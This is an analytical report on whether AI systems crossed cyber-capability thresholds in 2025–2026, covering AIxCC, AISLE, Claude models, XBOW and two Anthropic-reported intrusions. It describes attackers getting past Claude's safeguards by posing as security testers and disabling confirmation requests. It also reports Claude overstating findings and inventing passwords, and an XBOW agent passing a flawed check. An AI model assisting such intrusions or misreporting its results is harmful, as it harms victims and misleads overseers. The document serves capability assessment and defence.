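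DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the competing systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86 percent, up from 37 percent in the semifinal) and patched 43. DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70 and later corrected it to 63.

DARPA also reported 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and 11 patches for real flaws. Zhang and colleagues, who had access to the full competition database, later counted 25 real flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched. Every team found at least one real flaw.

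The average cost was about $152 per competition task, not per flaw found. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts a triggering input, a patch, an assessment of someone else's bug report, or a bundle of these as a success. Total spending was $359,000, or roughly $6,600 for each planted flaw found. That overstates the cost of a single find, because the total also paid for patches and for several teams finding the same flaws. Even so, $6,600 is far less than the higher bug-bounty payments, which DARPA puts at hundreds of thousands of dollars.

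AI's contribution to this success is harder to determine. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers, without a language model, on the same tasks and found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. They gave the fuzzers ideal conditions, including running them only where a flaw was known to exist. The competing systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzers missed, an advantage that Zhang and colleagues attribute mostly to language models. Some of those flaws required an input in a complicated format, such as a valid PDF, which stops a fuzzer much as Ferry's checksum did. In 15 of the 22 cases, the system had seen a recent code change that pointed towards the flaw, as Big Sleep had.

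The autonomous systems were not always reliable. Those that finished second and third stopped working partway through. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system using only basic techniques would have ranked in the top three if it had kept running. This weakness matters less for criminals than it did for the contestants, because criminals could restart a stalled system.

Teams did not have to write exploits. To prove a flaw, a system had to supply an input that made the program behave abnormally, typically by crashing. Such an input earned at most two points, while a patch could earn six. The results therefore provide a lot of evidence about automated discovery and repair but hardly any about automated attack. DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, did include writing exploits against opponents, although the target programs were made for the contest.

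### AISLE and OpenSSL

OpenSSL encrypts a large share of internet traffic, and security researchers have examined it for decades. AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, started searching it in August 2025. *AISLE Discovers Three of the Four OpenSSL Vulnerabilities of 2025* (Fort, 2025) reported the first results that October. On 27 January 2026, OpenSSL's maintainers announced 12 more vulnerabilities, all of which AISLE had reported. Ten carried CVE numbers from 2025, so the company could claim to have found 13 of that year's 14 OpenSSL vulnerabilities.

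The company rated one of the January flaws high, one moderate and ten low. The high-severity flaw could let an attacker run code remotely under specific conditions. Most of the others caused crashes or used up memory. Finding 12 new flaws in OpenSSL took impressive searching skill, since at least one dated back to 1998, but most of them would probably have been of limited use to an attacker.

AISLE's claim that its system worked "autonomously" applies mainly to the search for flaws. According to its press release, reprinted in AI Magazine's *AISLE Researchers Identify 12 New Security Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL Using AI-Driven Discovery*, AI discovered all 12 flaws and the company's researchers validated them. OpenSSL's maintainers then rechecked the reports and worked on the fixes, five of which came directly from AISLE's system. AISLE did not publish a working exploit for any of the flaws.

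This evidence is better than most companies' claims about their own products because the maintainers were involved. The OpenSSL Foundation's chief technology officer confirmed that AISLE had disclosed all 12 flaws and praised the quality of the reports. However, OpenSSL's public record, *Vulnerabilities 3.6*, credits the moderate flaw to a researcher at another firm, Metadust, as well as two people from AISLE. Someone without AISLE's system may therefore have been able to find at least one of the 12.

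In *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, the prominent security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) agreed with AISLE that the discovery was AI security research working as it should. He quoted a statement that called the flaws zero-days. The term fits them better than it fits Big Sleep's first find, because these flaws were in released versions and that one was not.

### The finds measured against the thresholds

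OpenAI's wording binds only OpenAI, but it can also be used to assess other companies' systems. None of the five cases involved reported damage or an attack by the AI system, so they provide no direct evidence that a system crossed the IDAIS red line, which concerns the ability to carry out costly attacks. The table covers the elements that are harder to judge.

| Case | Discovery | Human part | Target | Exploit by the AI system |
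|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, October 2024 | Yes, with a crashing query | Chose the code changes and judged exploitability | Widely used database engine, unreleased code | None shown |
| o3, May 2025 | Yes, as a written report | Chose the code and type of flaw, and read the reports | Linux kernel component | None shown |
| Big Sleep, July 2025 | Yes, according to Google | Supplied leads of unknown precision | Widely used database engine | None shown |
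| AI Cyber Challenge, August 2025 | Yes, with triggering inputs | None during the final | Real programs, mostly with planted flaws | None required |
| AISLE, from August 2025 | Yes | Validated the findings | Widely used encryption library | None claimed |

These cases fall far short of both routes to OpenAI's Critical level. The first requires working exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems. SQLite, Linux and OpenSSL are important targets, but no case went beyond finding flaws. The second requires a complete attack, which nobody attempted.

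The case of High is less clear-cut. A model can reach it by automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities, and one can reasonably argue that AI systems had done this by the end of 2025. The AI Cyber Challenge showed that AI systems could search for vulnerabilities for days without human involvement. The researchers in Illinois had already built agents that exploited known flaws, and an attacker could combine the two capabilities.

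But the argument combines results from different systems on different flaws. An agent that can exploit a simple flaw from a description may fail against a memory error in a modern kernel, so discovery and exploitation need to be shown on the same vulnerability. The phrase "operationally relevant" also excludes some of the best results, since an attacker gains nothing from a flaw that organisers planted in a contest copy of a program. On the public evidence, these systems met the discovery part of the wording, but nobody showed that they met the exploitation part.

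This does not show that the systems could not meet the threshold. Big Sleep's team wanted to help defenders, and the contest gave no points for exploits, so no one had much reason to try. To apply the threshold properly, a developer would have had to test whether the systems could meet it, using a good scaffold and many attempts.

The High threshold also requires the model to remove an existing bottleneck, and finding new flaws may not be the main one. Attackers do much of their damage with flaws that already have a patch. An attacker with a long list of companies that haven't installed those patches needs exploits more than another unknown flaw.

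Google DeepMind's thresholds of February 2025 lead to the same conclusion, because they were based on the cost of an attack. One covered models that cut an attacker's costs to a tenth or less. If finding a flaw made up 40 percent of the cost of an attack, a system that found flaws for free would still leave the attacker paying the other 60 percent, so it would not meet that threshold.

The OpenSSL flaws that had survived decades of expert review could well meet Meta's Cyber 2 requirement that a flaw take a human team at least a month to find. But Cyber 2 also requires reliable exploitation, and AISLE had not shown any exploits.

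### Does a defensive find prove offensive ability?

Many people would object that this separation is artificial. The search for a flaw is the same whether the finder wants to fix it or exploit it, and a crashing input is as useful to an attacker as to a maintainer. A criminal could have copied Big Sleep's method and kept the result secret. If Google is right about CVE-2025-6965, attackers and defenders knew about the same flaw at the same time.

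This objection is correct about discovery. It would be odd to say that a model is less capable because its owner sends the results to maintainers, so the defensive purpose of Big Sleep or AISLE is no reason to exclude their finds when judging whether a threshold has been met.

Finding a flaw does not make the rest of an attack easy. To use the first SQLite flaw, an attacker would have had to turn a corrupted pointer into control of the program and find a victim that let outsiders submit their own database queries. To use the ksmbd flaw, an attacker would have had to find a reachable server running that component and then carry out all the steps of exploiting a short-lived memory error. Delivering the exploit to a vulnerable machine and moving through the network afterwards are separate tasks.

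Results from 2026 show more clearly that a model can be much better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found vulnerabilities in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web pages' JavaScript code, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Opus 4.6 was newer than the models used in the 2025 cases and better at finding flaws, so its low success rate makes it much less likely that those models were good at exploitation and nobody had noticed.

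The gap did not last. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, produced 181 working exploits in the same experiment. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic had not specifically trained it to write exploits, and that the improvements that made it better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them. If these abilities improve together, success at defensive discovery is a useful warning that offensive ability will follow, though it is weak evidence that the ability already exists.

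Mythos Preview found many memory errors in the Linux kernel, including a number that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of those remotely. ksmbd, where o3 found its vulnerability, is the same broad kind of target. Treating o3's discovery as equivalent to a remote exploit when applying a threshold would therefore have overstated o3's ability, since a much stronger model could not achieve such an exploit almost a year later.

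### What Claude models found in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), Anthropic had given the model debuggers, fuzzers and other standard tools but no special instructions. It found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, which people checked and Anthropic rated high-severity. The Hacker News (2026) names Ghostscript, which processes documents, as one of the affected programs.

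Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, report another 22 vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 found in Firefox within two weeks. Mozilla, which makes the browser, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws it fixed in 2025. False alarms had become less of a problem where software could check for memory errors automatically. Carlini and colleagues say that Mozilla confirmed all 112 bugs Anthropic sent it. Nine months earlier, Heelan had read about 50 reports for each useful one.

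Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first offered only to selected partners and open-source developers, both found vulnerabilities and exploited them. In one case, it found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system often used on servers, and wrote an exploit that gives an outsider full control of a machine running FreeBSD's file-sharing service. The prompt was little more than a request to find vulnerabilities and write exploits for them, and nobody helped with either step after that.

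This combination was missing from the 2025 cases, and it fits OpenAI's wording for High well. It also shows how vague "hardened" is, since FreeBSD has protections against this type of attack but none of them applied to the faulty code. Carlini and colleagues might have dismissed the flaw as unexploitable if the model had not tried to exploit it. Someone reading only the discovery report could have made the same mistake, so exploit attempts can help defenders decide what to fix first.

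In tests on roughly a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs, which Opus 4.6 never did. It also wrote nearly a dozen Linux kernel exploits that each combine two to four flaws, although an attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine to use them. When Anthropic's researchers gave it 100 known Linux flaws, it picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. Anthropic employees with no formal security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one the next morning.

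A thousand attempts to find flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total and found several dozen. One was a 27-year-old mistake that lets an attacker crash machines over a network. The attempt that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which of the thousand would do so.

The total number of finds is large but uncertain. *Project Glasswing* (skybrian, 2026) quotes Anthropic's 22 May update, which lists 23,019 suspected flaws in open-source software. The model rated 6,202 of these as high or critical. In an earlier sample of 198 reports, human experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89 percent of the time. Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities* reports a separate count for companies that Anthropic had invited to use the model on their own software. Both counts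 are far higher than the 25 real flaws from DARPA's final.

Outsiders cannot check most of this yet. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. He also rejected the claim that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models, but gave no measurements. Anthropic has good reason to withhold details of flaws that attackers could still use. In April it published hashes, short codes computed from some of the unpublished reports, so that people can later confirm that those reports existed by then. Thousands of other findings have no published hash, so outsiders cannot check them even in this way.

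The delay in patching is easier to measure. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger and another 2,096 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers but that had no confirmed fix. Only 9.8 percent of the findings had reached a maintainer. Some of the rest will turn out to be false alarms or too minor to matter, but people have to check them first, and the model can find new candidates faster than people can check them.

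## An AI system first in a bug-bounty ranking

XBOW, an AI system that looks for flaws in websites, came closer to exploitation than the other systems of 2025 because it had to show that an attack worked. Oege de Moor, who had overseen GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, founded the company of the same name in January 2024 to automate penetration testing, in which companies pay hackers to try to break into their systems. He said such a test costs an average of $18,000 for a single system, according to The Star's *One of the best hackers in the US is an AI bot* (2025).

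The company first tried XBOW on practice puzzles and on open-source programs whose code XBOW could read. It then moved to HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to look for flaws in their live systems. XBOW had no inside knowledge of those systems.

### Two first places

In June 2025, XBOW reached first place in HackerOne's US ranking by reputation, a score based on the reports a hacker has sent. Michiel Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, confirmed this and said no company's AI product had done it before. Users in a forum thread titled *XBOW, an autonomous penetration tester, has reached the top spot on HackerOne* said the result was for the second quarter of 2025. A country's ranking includes only hackers who choose to state their country, according to HackerOne's *Leaderboards*, so XBOW may not have been ahead of every American on the platform.

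On 18 August the company's head of security, Nico Waisman (2025), claimed first place worldwide in *XBOW on HackerOne*, again for the second quarter. Prins confirmed only the US ranking, so the worldwide claim is the company's own. It is also slightly ambiguous, because HackerOne had started to list individuals separately from companies and other groups on 5 August, and Waisman did not specify which list he meant.

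### Why volume raises the score

Under the rules in HackerOne's *Reputation*, which may differ slightly from those of mid-2025, a report earns 7 points if the company accepts it as valid. If the company also pays a bounty, the hacker gets another 10 to 50 points, depending on how the payment compares with the company's usual ones. A report that the company closes as "informative" earns nothing. One closed as "not applicable" loses the hacker 5 points, but the hacker can avoid the penalty by withdrawing the report before the company closes it.

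Suppose one hacker spends three months finding 10 severe flaws and gets the maximum points for each, totaling 570. Another reports 100 minor flaws and gets the smallest bounty bonus for each, totaling 1,700. The second hacker would still be far ahead after submitting 50 more reports that companies closed as not applicable.

HackerOne also calculates two averages that don't grow with volume. Its *Signal & Impact* defines Signal as average reputation per report and Impact as average reputation per bounty, on a scale from 0 to 50. CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* reports that Prins put XBOW at around 17. This figure is almost certainly Impact. CyberScoop calls it a reputation score, but every new account starts with a reputation of 100. A bounty slightly below a company's average earns 15 points and one above the average earns at least 25, so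 a score of 17 suggests that XBOW mostly found flaws of ordinary value.

### What happened to the reports

XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, published in June 2025, says that the company submitted nearly 1,060 reports and gives these outcomes:

| Outcome | Reports | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | The company had dealt with the flaw |
| Triaged | 303 | The company had accepted the report but not resolved it |
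| New | 33 | Nobody had read the report yet |
| Pending | 125 | The company had not decided |
| Duplicate | 208 | Someone had already reported the flaw |
| Informative | 209 | The company saw nothing it needed to fix |
| Not applicable | 36 | Invalid or outside the rules; XBOW's staff withdrew most of these |

These figures add up to 1,044, so about 16 reports are missing. Companies had accepted 433 reports by then, about 41 percent of the total. That share understates XBOW's accuracy because 158 reports were still waiting for a decision. Companies had accepted 49 percent of the 886 reports they had decided on. Most of the duplicates were probably real flaws too, and counting them would raise the share to 72 percent. The duplicates are evidence that XBOW could find flaws, but the affected companies learned nothing new from them.

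XBOW's own figures contradict its claim, in the same account, that companies confirmed every submission as a real security issue. Some of the reports marked informative may have described real flaws that a company's policy excluded, such as flaws in another firm's product, but the company had not accepted those reports.

XBOW gives severity ratings only for the previous 90 days: 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. A third of these 885 reports were rated high or critical. But companies had accepted only 433 reports in all, so more than half of the 885 had been rated but not accepted, and the 54 critical reports may not all be confirmed flaws.

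NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* gives a total of 285 vulnerabilities without explanation. This might be an earlier count or include only some kinds of report. A third figure, 174, comes from a separate scan of open-source programs that Dolan-Gavitt (2025) describes in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*.

### How XBOW found and checked flaws

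HackerOne had hundreds of thousands of potential targets, more than a start-up could afford to test. Language models and staff read the companies' rules to find which sites XBOW was allowed to attack. They made at least one mistake, and a company that banned automatic scanners expelled XBOW from its program. Software then scored the permitted sites using signs such as login forms and firewalls. It also grouped sites that looked alike so XBOW would not waste time on copies.

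For each target, staff gave XBOW a web address and sometimes a login. It then worked alone, often making many attempts. De Moor told CyberScoop that if a task took more than 100 attempts, engineers saw this as a sign the system needed adjusting. In the open-source scan, XBOW attacked each program 100 times for each of four groups of flaws.

Making so many attempts produces many false claims. Dolan-Gavitt, a researcher at XBOW, compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. Suppose that only one of 10,000 suspected flaws is real, and a language model classifies each with 99 percent accuracy. It will probably identify the real one, but it will also label about 100 false ones as real, and someone will have to read them all.

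XBOW's solution was to make the agent provide evidence that ordinary code could check. For cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run a script in the browser of someone visiting a trusted site, the agent had to supply a web address that would trigger the attack. An automated browser opened the address, and a program checked whether the script ran on the right site. If the agent claimed it could slip commands into a site's database, it had to supply one request that would make the database wait one second and another that would make it wait five. The program sent both and timed the replies.

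Black Hat's *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (2025) explains that checks like these let an agent make any number of attempts without giving people more to review. Heelan had no such check for o3's reports on the Linux kernel.

The checks were not perfect, despite the title of Dolan-Gavitt's talk. In one case the programmers forgot to require a normal web address, and the agent passed the check with an address that was itself a script. In the open-source scan, XBOW's staff could hide a secret file on a server and challenge the agent to fetch it. They couldn't do that on the servers of companies on HackerOne, so some of the checks there were less reliable. XBOW also acknowledges that it sometimes used a language model to check findings. De Moor put the rate of false alarms at 0 to 10 percent, depending on the type of flaw.

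### What people still did

XBOW describes its system as fully autonomous, but HackerOne required human experts to investigate and confirm every flaw an AI system found before submitting it. Prins announced this rule in *Welcome, Hackbots* in February 2025. XBOW's security team therefore reviewed all the findings before submission. People also built the system, helped choose its targets and adjusted it when it got stuck.

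Commenters on Hacker News pointed out that the company had not said how many findings its staff reviewed to arrive at 1,060 reports. The claim of autonomy depends heavily on that number. Reviewing 1,100 findings would have added little, but if the staff reviewed 10,000, they did much of the work of separating real flaws from false ones, and an attacker without such experts would have got much less out of the system.

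### XBOW measured against the triggers

XBOW is stronger evidence than Big Sleep or AISLE that AI has met OpenAI's High threshold, because the same system found flaws and showed that it could exploit them. The flaws were also in live systems, so they better fit the threshold's phrase "operationally relevant". One flaw, in Palo Alto Networks' VPN product GlobalProtect, affected more than 2,000 machines.

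However, most of these exploits were probably much easier to build than one for a memory error in an operating system. Making a harmless message appear in a browser is enough to prove cross-site scripting. An attacker would still have to lure a victim to the address and do something useful with the script. XBOW also reported far more dangerous flaws that let an outsider run commands on a server, but it did not say how many of those the companies accepted.

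The companies on HackerOne had agreed to be tested. XBOW's results still count as evidence of capability, but bounty hunters stop once they have proved and reported a flaw. The results are therefore not evidence of a complete attack, which Meta's Cyber 1 and one route to OpenAI's Critical level require. No losses were reported either, so the results are at most indirect evidence about the IDAIS red line.

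It is hard to judge how well defended the targets were. Waisman calls them hardened, and they included systems belonging to Amazon, PayPal and Sony. But large companies also have old and neglected websites, and XBOW mentions 30-year-old technology. Nothing suggests that XBOW had working exploits for many hardened critical systems, which the other route to Critical requires.

In its account of these results, XBOW did not name the language model it used. It is therefore unclear which developer, if any, should have counted the results, and whether that developer's own tests had used a scaffold as good as XBOW's.

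### What a ranking can show

XBOW finished first with a score nearly 25 percent higher than that of its closest human competitor, according to TechSpot, but it could have gained that lead in points through volume alone, without being the best hacker in the United States. It could work day and night and test thousands of sites at once, while many of its competitors hunted for bugs in their spare time. Prins said that HackerOne separated companies from individuals partly because XBOW had several people and investors' money behind it. A forum user called hinterlands added that many HackerOne programs pay little and do not attract the best researchers.

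A test that gives everyone the same tasks is better evidence of skill. De Moor (2024), in *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester*, reports one with 104 tasks that outside testing firms wrote for the company. XBOW and the best human tester each solved 85 percent, but XBOW needed 28 minutes and the human had 40 hours. These are the company's own figures, and the testers knew that each task contained a flaw. Even so, the results suggest that XBOW's main advantage over a good human tester was speed.

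XBOW also had trouble finding flaws that depend on what an application is supposed to allow. De Moor gave the example of a medical website where a doctor may see many patients' prescriptions but a patient may see only their own. XBOW had to be told that prescriptions were private. In August 2025, HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI* reported that individual researchers still found most of the high-impact flaws.

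### The case for taking volume seriously

XBOW's rank is a poor measure of skill because it reflects constant operation and a large number of ordinary flaws, but those features are close to what OpenAI's High threshold describes. The threshold requires removing bottlenecks to scale, which does not take exceptional skill. A criminal who wants to break into 500 small companies would get more use from a system that tries ordinary attacks on thousands of websites and discards its own failures than from a flaw that only a handful of experts could find. XBOW sent 65 reports between September 2024 and February 2025, and by late June the total was about 1,060.

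I give this argument considerable weight, but it has two problems, the first of which is cost. De Moor admitted that XBOW earned less in bounties than it cost to run, so finding flaws in such volume was not yet cheap. This does not settle the matter, since some programs pay nothing and a criminal might earn far more from the same flaw. The company published no cost per flaw, so nobody outside could compare XBOW's costs with a human attacker's or check them against Google DeepMind's threshold of a tenfold cut.

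As with the defensive finds, finding flaws may also not have been the bottleneck. Casey Ellis, the founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, told CyberScoop that discovery "isn't the hard part" of bug-bounty work. Ordinary scanners could already find some of the simpler flaws, and an attacker who gets into 500 companies still has to do something profitable in each. XBOW's case for High is therefore plausible, and stronger than that of any defensive find of 2025, but not conclusive.

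*Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) dates the start of AI-driven volume on HackerOne to February 2026 and calls the period before it "human-only". That cannot be literally true, given XBOW's reports, but it suggests that XBOW had not changed the overall numbers much in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, HackerOne received 130 percent more reports than a year earlier. Many were duplicates or impossible to verify, so the number of usable flaws probably grew more slowly. XBOW's finds had also become more serious by then. XBOW (2026) reported a critical flaw in Gitea, a program for hosting code, that let outsiders read files without logging in and could lead to control of the server.

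## Intrusions carried out largely by AI

XBOW attacked companies that had agreed to the tests, and it stopped once it had proved a flaw. In 2025 Anthropic reported two cases in which intruders used its model Claude to break into organisations and steal data. These cases are the best evidence from that year about the triggers that concern complete attacks, but they are hard to check because nearly everything the public knows about them comes from Anthropic.

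### Extortion with a person in charge

The first case became public in August 2025, in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). A criminal used Claude Code, a product that lets Claude write and run programs, to steal organisations' data, then threatened to publish it unless they paid. Anthropic calls the operation GTG-2002. In about a month it "potentially" affected at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

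Claude helped at every stage. It scanned thousands of VPN connections for weak ones, then searched the networks behind them for important machines and passwords. It disguised the criminal's tools so antivirus software would not recognise them. Later it read the victims' financial records, worked out how much to demand from each, and wrote ransom notes that included figures from those records.

The ransom notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, although Anthropic says elsewhere in the same report that demands occasionally exceeded $500,000. It does not say whether anyone paid.

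Anthropic's two accounts of this case give different impressions of who was in charge. In August it wrote that Claude had made "both tactical and strategic decisions", such as how to get into a network and which data to take. In November it wrote that people had still been "very much in the loop". Both descriptions can be true if the criminal set the goals and gave the orders while Claude worked out the details. Anthropic also said that Claude gave real-time assistance and guidance during the break-ins, which suggests the criminal was at the keyboard for much of the time.

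### The espionage campaign

The second case was an espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. One of the company's automatic detection systems flagged suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, less than two weeks after the first attack it could confirm. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

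The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Most of the attempts failed. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, although some press coverage suggested that all the targets had been breached.

Before the campaign, the group built a scaffold that divided each attack into small jobs, gave them to separate instances of Claude, and tracked the results. An attack could therefore continue for days without anyone having to re-enter what Claude had already done. The group got past Claude's safeguards by presenting the work as legitimate security testing and concealing its overall purpose.

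Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. In the first, people chose a target and entered it into the system, and Claude did very little. In the second, Claude carried out reconnaissance on several targets at once. At one organisation that the group broke into, Claude mapped the internal network and picked out the most valuable systems, such as databases.

The third phase was finding a way in. In Anthropic's example, Claude found a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider make a company's server send requests, sometimes to internal machines that the outsider could not reach directly. Claude looked up ways to exploit the flaw, wrote the attack code, tested it and reported the results. After a person read the report and approved the attack, Claude used the exploit to get in and started exploring the internal network.

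Before anyone approved the attack, Claude had already tested its code by checking whether it could make a system connect back to the attackers. It probably ran that test on the victim's own server, and if so, part of the attack took place before the approval.

In the fourth phase, Claude collected passwords and other credentials and tested which systems each one opened. People reviewed what it had collected and decided whether it could enter especially sensitive systems. In the fifth, Claude searched databases, created a hidden account so that the group could return, and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People made the final decision about which data to take. In the sixth, Claude documented each attack as it progressed. Anthropic found signs that the group then passed its access to other teams.

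Most of the tools were open-source programs that professional security testers also use, such as network scanners and password crackers. The group wrote its own code mainly to connect these tools to Claude.

Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The human operators therefore had to check its claims, which used up some of the time that automation had saved.

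### What "80–90 percent" measures

The best-known claim about the campaign is that AI did 80 to 90 percent of it, but Anthropic has applied that figure to different things. Its report refers to tactical operations in one place and tactical work in another, while its public summary applies the figure to the whole campaign. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities, testified to Congress in December 2025. In the hearing record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), his written statement refers to campaign tasks, and his spoken remarks refer to work that people previously had to do.

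Claude's share of the operations could be very different from its share of the work. If Claude runs 900 quick scans and a person spends a day deciding which company to attack, Claude has carried out nearly all the operations but perhaps not most of the work. Anthropic did not publish its calculation, but it says it analysed the pace of the campaign, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, so its estimate probably reflects the amount of activity more than its difficulty or importance.

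Anthropic does give times for two examples, which allow a rough check:

| Example | Claude's time | People's time | People's share of the total | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | About 1–14% | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack |
| Copying a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | About 1–14% | Reviewed the findings and approved which data to take |

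In the first example, the human share of the time is lowest if people spent 2 minutes and Claude spent 4 hours, and highest if people spent 10 minutes and Claude spent 1 hour. The real range was probably narrower, because a longer job is likely to need a longer review. If the shortest reviews went with the shortest jobs, and the longest with the longest, people supplied 3 to 4 percent of the time in the first example and 4 to 5 percent in the second.

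This is less than the 10 to 20 percent of total effort that Anthropic attributes to people. People may have spent the rest of their effort choosing targets and checking Claude's false claims, neither of which appears in the examples. The examples may also show attacks that went unusually smoothly.

The estimate also seems to leave out the work of building the scaffold. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest part of the system and said that people did it, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. If the attacks took 600 hours, including 60 hours of human work, and building the scaffold took people another 600, the human share would be 55 percent instead of 10. That share would fall each time the group reused the scaffold, so leaving out the construction makes more sense for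 predicting future attacks than for describing the first one.

Hours are an imperfect measure because Claude can do much more in an hour than a person can. Graham preliminarily estimated that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator. Counting the operator, that is ten of eleven people, or 91 percent, which is close to the top of Anthropic's range. However, both estimates come from the same company and the same records, so they do little to confirm each other.

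### Work and permission

By any of these measures, Claude did most of the hands-on work. But people gave every authorisation that Anthropic describes. They approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to steal. Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six such decisions per hacking campaign. Whether the intrusions met the trigger depends on whether "autonomously" refers to doing the work or to authorising it.

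Descriptions of the campaign differ on how autonomous it was. Anthropic's public summary refers to an attack "without substantial human intervention", while Klein told CyberScoop that it was neither fully automatic nor fully agentic. *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), from the House Committee on Homeland Security, calls the operation "AI-assisted, partially autonomous" in its headline. At the hearing three weeks later, Josh Brecheen, one of the two subcommittee chairmen, said such attacks could now happen with little to no human interaction.

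The wording of the triggers helps somewhat. The IDAIS red line covers a system that can "autonomously execute" attacks, which can naturally be read as a condition about who does the work of carrying them out. Both routes to OpenAI's Critical level are stricter, and the operators did more than either allows, because they approved exploits and made several decisions after choosing the target.

Because these triggers concern what a model can do, it also matters whether the attacks depended on the judgement of the operators who approved Claude's requests. If a short program in the same scaffold had answered "approved" to every request and the attacks would still have succeeded, then Claude had the ability to act alone, and the approvals only kept the operators in control. If Claude would instead have wasted days on passwords that did not exist, or set off alarms by attacking the wrong machine,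 then the operators were supplying judgement that it lacked.

Nobody has published such an experiment, and the evidence is mixed. Graham testified that the attack "fundamentally required a human operator" at several points, and Anthropic considers Claude's false claims an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But software can detect some of these errors. A made-up password fails as soon as somebody tries it, and Claude was already testing the passwords it collected. XBOW had shown that programs could check many kinds of claimed exploit. It also seems unlikely that a person could supply much technical skill in a review of two to ten minutes, beyond rejecting an obviously wrong plan.

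Counting approvals can also mislead. In the extortion case, Anthropic published a simulated summary of one of the criminal's sessions, in which the criminal had turned off Claude's requests for confirmation. That operation may have had fewer formal approvals than the espionage campaign, even though a person was directing it much more closely.

The most reasonable conclusion is that Claude carried out the espionage attacks largely autonomously but was not in charge of them. If an autonomous system must also decide for itself when to proceed, the condition was not met, and the IDAIS scientists gave no definition that rules out this reading.

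### Criticism of Anthropic's account

Many security researchers criticised the November report, mainly because it contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses or malicious files that other organisations can look for in their own systems. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that investigators usually publish such evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that the report contained nothing defenders could act on. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who rated it "90% Flex 10% Value".

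Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Graham later testified that the recipients included other leading AI developers. This is a good answer to the complaint that Anthropic had left defenders without help, at least for those with an agreement, but it does not help anyone else verify the report. Anthropic also named no victims, so outsiders could not check the account with them.

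However, indicators would have proved less than the critics implied. They could show that someone had broken into a network from a certain address, but not whether a person or Claude had chosen each command, because both would leave much the same traces on the victim's machines. An outsider would need the records of the Claude sessions to check the 80 to 90 percent figure. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, asked for more relevant evidence. According to CyberScoop, she gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but asked for prompts, code samples and failures, and pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how often people had stepped in.

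Another researcher, Daniel Card, dismissed the report as "marketing guff". BleepingComputer quoted him in an article, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, and reported that Anthropic did not answer its technical questions. Anthropic stood to gain from the report, because a model that can do the work of ten hackers sounds impressive, and Graham used his testimony to argue for tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China. But the company was also admitting that a foreign intelligence operation had misused its product and that it took most of two weeks to notice. A company interested only in publicity could have chosen an easier story. Anthropic's incentives are a reason to treat the percentage with caution, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the campaign took place.

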